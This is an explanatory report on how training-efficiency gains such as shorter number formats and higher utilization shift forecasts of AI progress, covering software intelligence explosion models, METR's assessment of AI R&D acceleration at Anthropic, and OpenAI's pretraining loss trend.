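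Patel and Han's results can be used to check how Byrnes divided the 110-fold drop among models, data and optimizations. They start from GPT-2's recipe and a copy of its training data, and their largest runs are within about a factor of ten of nanochat's. Their factors of 3.7 for models and 12.0 for data multiply to 44, close to the 40 from Byrnes's guesses of 5 and 8. Dividing the drop by 44 leaves 2.5 for optimizations, the same as his guess. The match is partly luck, because the tests differ and nanochat uses a different collection of text, FineWeb-Edu.

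A factor of 2.5 is about a seventh of the whole gain on a logarithmic scale, and is equivalent to growth of 14% a year. Raising utilization from 20% to 50% would produce it. Another 2.5-fold increase on the same chips would require 125% utilization, which is impossible, so any further gain of that size would have to come from a shorter number format or new hardware.

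## What efficiency gains do to forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress start from the growth of training compute, so forecasters can express an efficiency gain in months. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of G a year, and a new number format or kernel makes training g times as efficient. Developers then reach every later point on the trend sooner by

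months gained = 12 × log(g) / log(G)

Epoch AI puts G at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. The table uses that rate.

| One-off gain | Factor | Months of trend |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 instead of BF16, as measured on four B300s | 1.21 | 1.4 |
| A format that trains 1.5 times faster and keeps 90% of the effective parameters | 1.35 | 2.2 |
| One full doubling | 2 | 5.2 |
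| Utilization of 50% instead of 20% | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 1 bit instead of 16, if every halving doubled the speed and cost no accuracy | 16 | 21 |

No known method comes close to the last row. The best format gives a gain of about a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, or three to six months, assuming the accuracy losses that Panferov and colleagues measured and that multiplication takes 70% to 90% of the time.

The number of months an efficiency gain is worth also depends on how fast training compute is growing for other reasons. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, a doubling from efficiency would be worth nine months of growth instead of five. Efficiency gains therefore matter most to a forecast when developers can't get many more chips.

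### Steps, slopes and gains already in the trend

A one-off gain raises the trend line once, while a continuing gain makes it steeper. Suppose one company gets a single 1.35-fold gain from a new format, and another improves its efficiency by 10% every year. The first company is ahead for about three years. After ten years, its gain is still 1.35-fold, while the second company's is about 2.6-fold.

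The single gain brings every forecast date forward by 2.2 months, however distant the date is. The yearly gain raises annual growth in training compute from 5-fold to 5.5-fold, so its effect increases with distance. It brings a target two years away forward by 1.3 months and one four years away forward by 2.7 months.

Separate efficiency gains can add up to steady growth if they arrive regularly. A 1.35-fold gain every three years equals growth of about 10% a year, for as long as developers keep finding new gains.

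The past trend may already include gains from shorter number formats. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If shorter formats accounted for one doubling, compute would have grown only 5,000-fold without them, or 4.4-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Extending the 5-fold trend for another six years would then assume a similar doubling from some source, and 4-bit training might only keep the trend going.

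### How forecasters include efficiency

Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to more chips working in parallel, longer training runs, and more powerful and cost-effective chips. It expects the trend to continue through 2030. Epoch AI doesn't list number formats and utilization separately, but both affect how many FLOP each chip delivers.

Four more years of growth at the current rate, as projected, would multiply training compute by 625. By a rough calculation, spending, which grows 3.5-fold a year, would supply a factor of 150, and more FLOP per dollar would supply the remaining factor of 4.2. Better chips, measured in a fixed number format, explain most or all of the gain in FLOP per dollar, so better utilization and shorter formats add at most about 10% a year. Without that 10%, training compute would be about three months behind the projection at the end of 2030. If FLOP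 per dollar stopped improving altogether, it would be eleven months behind.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI progress from 2025 through 2027, when AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%. At 65%, actual progress falls about four months further behind the scenario every year. A one-off efficiency gain could close some of that gap, but the gap would then keep growing at the same rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo do not simply extend the current pace, because they expect slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers.

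*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how the group's current model estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original method used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. The forecasters were dissatisfied with this method because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need.

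They now prefer a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus 1 doubles and extend that trend. For example, if the uplift is 2, the next three doublings would take it to 3, 5 and 9.

A gain from lower precision equals fewer months of growth in a forecast of effective compute than in the table above, because effective compute grows faster than physical compute. If software efficiency improves 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a doubling equals 3.1 months of growth and a 1.35-fold gain equals 1.3 months.

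### AI that improves its own software

The case for continuing growth relies on AI taking over the research that makes AI more efficient. AI already writes some kernels, and it could also look for better training methods, data and model designs. Each improvement would help it find the next one. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought studies whether this loop could produce a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating with nearly the same stock of chips.

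Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that in many models the answer depends on one parameter:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The inputs are researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments. An r of 2 means that efficiency has doubled twice each time the inputs doubled. If AI did all the research, doubling software efficiency would also double the research input from the same chips.

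- With r = 2, keeping up the pace after each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research input. The AI supplies twice as much, so the next doubling comes sooner.
- With r = 0.5, keeping up the pace takes four times as much input. The AI still supplies only twice as much, so progress slows down.

The dividing line is r = 1. In Davidson's simulations, curves with r above 1 rise steeply within five to eight months of full automation, towards a million-fold improvement in software, while curves with r below 1 rise slowly.

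Kernels and number formats could supply only a small part of such an explosion. A million-fold improvement is about 20 doublings. Raising utilization from 40% to 80% would supply one doubling, and better use of low-precision formats might supply another. The rest would have to come from algorithms and data.

One-off gains can also make r look too high. Suppose a company measures efficiency by cost and finds a 3-fold gain a year, of which kernels and formats contribute 14%. Without their contribution, the yearly gain is 2.6-fold, which lowers r by 12%. An estimate of 1.1 would fall to 0.97, below the dividing line. A company that counts FLOP instead of dollars avoids this error.

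#### Compute for experiments

Even with AI doing the work of many more researchers, progress could still be slow if testing ideas meant waiting for chips. Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much extra labour it takes to speed up progress by a given amount.

Effective compute grows partly through physical compute and partly through compute multipliers, the improvements that researchers find. If each contributes 1 unit of growth a year, then to double the total from 2 to 4 while physical compute grows at its old pace, researchers must find multipliers three times as fast. If multipliers had contributed two-thirds of the growth, researchers would need to find them 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

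Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

Finding multipliers two to three times as fast with the same experiment compute takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. The faster pace also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the required labour keeps rising. Cotra's best guess is that Anthropic currently needs about 10 times as much labour, which is close to the 12-fold speedup its staff informally report.

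In this model, lower precision and faster kernels affect progress indirectly as well as directly. If they let the same chips run 1.35 times as many experiments, discovery becomes √1.35, or about 1.16, times as fast. A one-off efficiency gain can therefore make the trend steeper for a while, but the effect fades as the easier ideas run out, unless AI-driven research is itself accelerating. Small experiments may gain less than large training runs because they spend a larger share of their time on kernel launches and format conversions.

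#### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Many algorithms help more at larger scales. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that discovers the method and then scales up its training runs will measure the larger gain. In a software-only explosion, compute would stay nearly constant, so the company would get only the smaller gain. Estimates of r based on past data would then be too high.

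Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each new model with their recent algorithms. In another example with invented numbers, a company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should run the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

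Even this correction could change the forecast. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5 is 24% smaller than one of 3.3, which lowers r by the same percentage. An explosion would still follow if r was first estimated at 2, but not if it was estimated at 1.2. The correction is larger for studies that compare algorithms many years apart. For instance, much of the measured gain from LSTMs to Transformers comes from comparing them at a far larger scale than anyone used when the Transformer was new.

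The gain from low-precision number formats also depends on scale, since NVFP4 speeds up training more for large models than for small ones. A company that could not train larger models would miss some of that gain.

Davidson wants companies to publish the comparison at equal compute, which would replace his invented numbers with real ones.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on this feedback loop is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing.

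METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and was 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

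METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This also rules out faster kernels and shorter number formats if compute is measured in FLOP actually performed, since that measure includes the extra work they make possible. If compute is measured in chips or chip-hours, a gain in speed per chip could still explain part of the acceleration.

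Outsiders can check only part of the case that AI R&D is accelerating, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw detailed data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and unreleased models. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding.

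#### Other readings of the same data

Critics have suggested that reinforcement learning explains the acceleration better than AI-assisted research does. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. AI could do little to help researchers when those first models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread begun that year and still in use, points out that this first acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor about a year later. Since each company had one roughly twofold acceleration, Anthropic's may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later.

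Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some support for this. It compares four measures of progress, and the one based on the WeirdML V2 test shows no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If better research were improving models on all kinds of tasks, this measure should probably have accelerated too, though one test is weak evidence.

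Anthropic's data may also combine a one-time jump with a continuing trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fitted new lines to METR's chart and found a good match with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's line of larger models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A forecaster who treats the jump as part of the trend will overestimate progress in the following year.

The public data are not enough to determine why AI progress sped up. METR and nostalgebraist agree that something other than AI-assisted research probably helped in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept the pace high since then, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. If reinforcement learning is the cause, the faster pace could continue for years, but there would be no reason to expect further acceleration.

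#### How forecasters responded

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. Davidson became much more confident in the first link and a little more confident in the third. On the second, he thinks a doubled pace of progress rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because growth in labour had sped up while growth in compute had not. But bottlenecks could still appear later, and he considers an intelligence explosion far from certain. Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

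The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this by November 2026 was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They roughly define such a researcher as an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

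| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

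The first four methods extend observed results, which already include any gains from kernels and number formats, so a forecaster should not add those gains again. The last method's predicted date depends on what the method has to match, and it moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026.

These forecasts moved much further than a single efficiency gain could have moved them. They depend far more on the strength of the feedback loop than on the next number format. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines in the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 and now expects one in 2027. A 1.35-fold efficiency gain would have changed the date by one or two months.

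### The drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss provides another test of whether recent progress is a one-time jump or a sustained trend. Pachocki published it in November 2026 as a possible basis for shared safety limits. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 and gives their loss on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Until February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

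One explanation involves no lasting change in the pace of research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then combine the ideas accumulated over those two years with much larger training runs, because its stock of chips had grown. The five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would also have been enough for another large training run, which outside estimates put at three to four months.

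Under the scaling laws, such a backlog could have a large effect. If a company's pretraining runs stay the same size for two years while the frontier trend continues, it has to scale them up 25-fold to catch up. That increase would lower loss by about 15% on the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020. Doubling training speed with a shorter number format would lower loss by about 3%, before accounting for rounding errors in the calculations.

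Alternatively, AI may already be speeding up pretraining research, as METR believes it is at Anthropic. Pachocki expects AI to help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. If OpenAI has instead been working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, loss should keep falling quickly even when training compute grows at its normal rate.

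Part of the break could also come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (thezvi) warns that the figures may not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the newer tokens hold more text each, they are harder to predict, so models from GPT-4o onwards would look worse than they are. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little text to test on.

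With so few models after February 2026, several steps close together would look the same as a steeper slope. None of these explanations includes a figure for number formats or kernels, and OpenAI discloses too little about its training for outsiders to estimate one. Faster kernels and shorter number formats may have helped make the larger runs affordable, but no public evidence shows that they caused the break.

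### Progress that loss does not measure

Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, published on 4 December 2026, also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

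Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of the progress in open-weight models doesn't show up in pretraining loss. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this also held for closed models, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not, especially if companies responded to a limit by putting more effort into other kinds of training. Kaplan has the same worry about reinforcement learning.

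The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend but general measures of capability, such as ECI, did not. In December, METR researchers suggested as a possible explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from generating more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone confirms an explanation, forecasters have no good reason to infer sevenfold faster progress in capability from a sevenfold faster fall in loss.

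The gap between loss and capability matters especially for low precision. In Nvidia's reinforcement learning tests, FP8 sped up answer generation for a mixture-of-experts model more than it sped up pretraining in most developers' measurements. A company could use that speed to give its models more reinforcement learning, which might make them much more capable without changing their pretraining loss.
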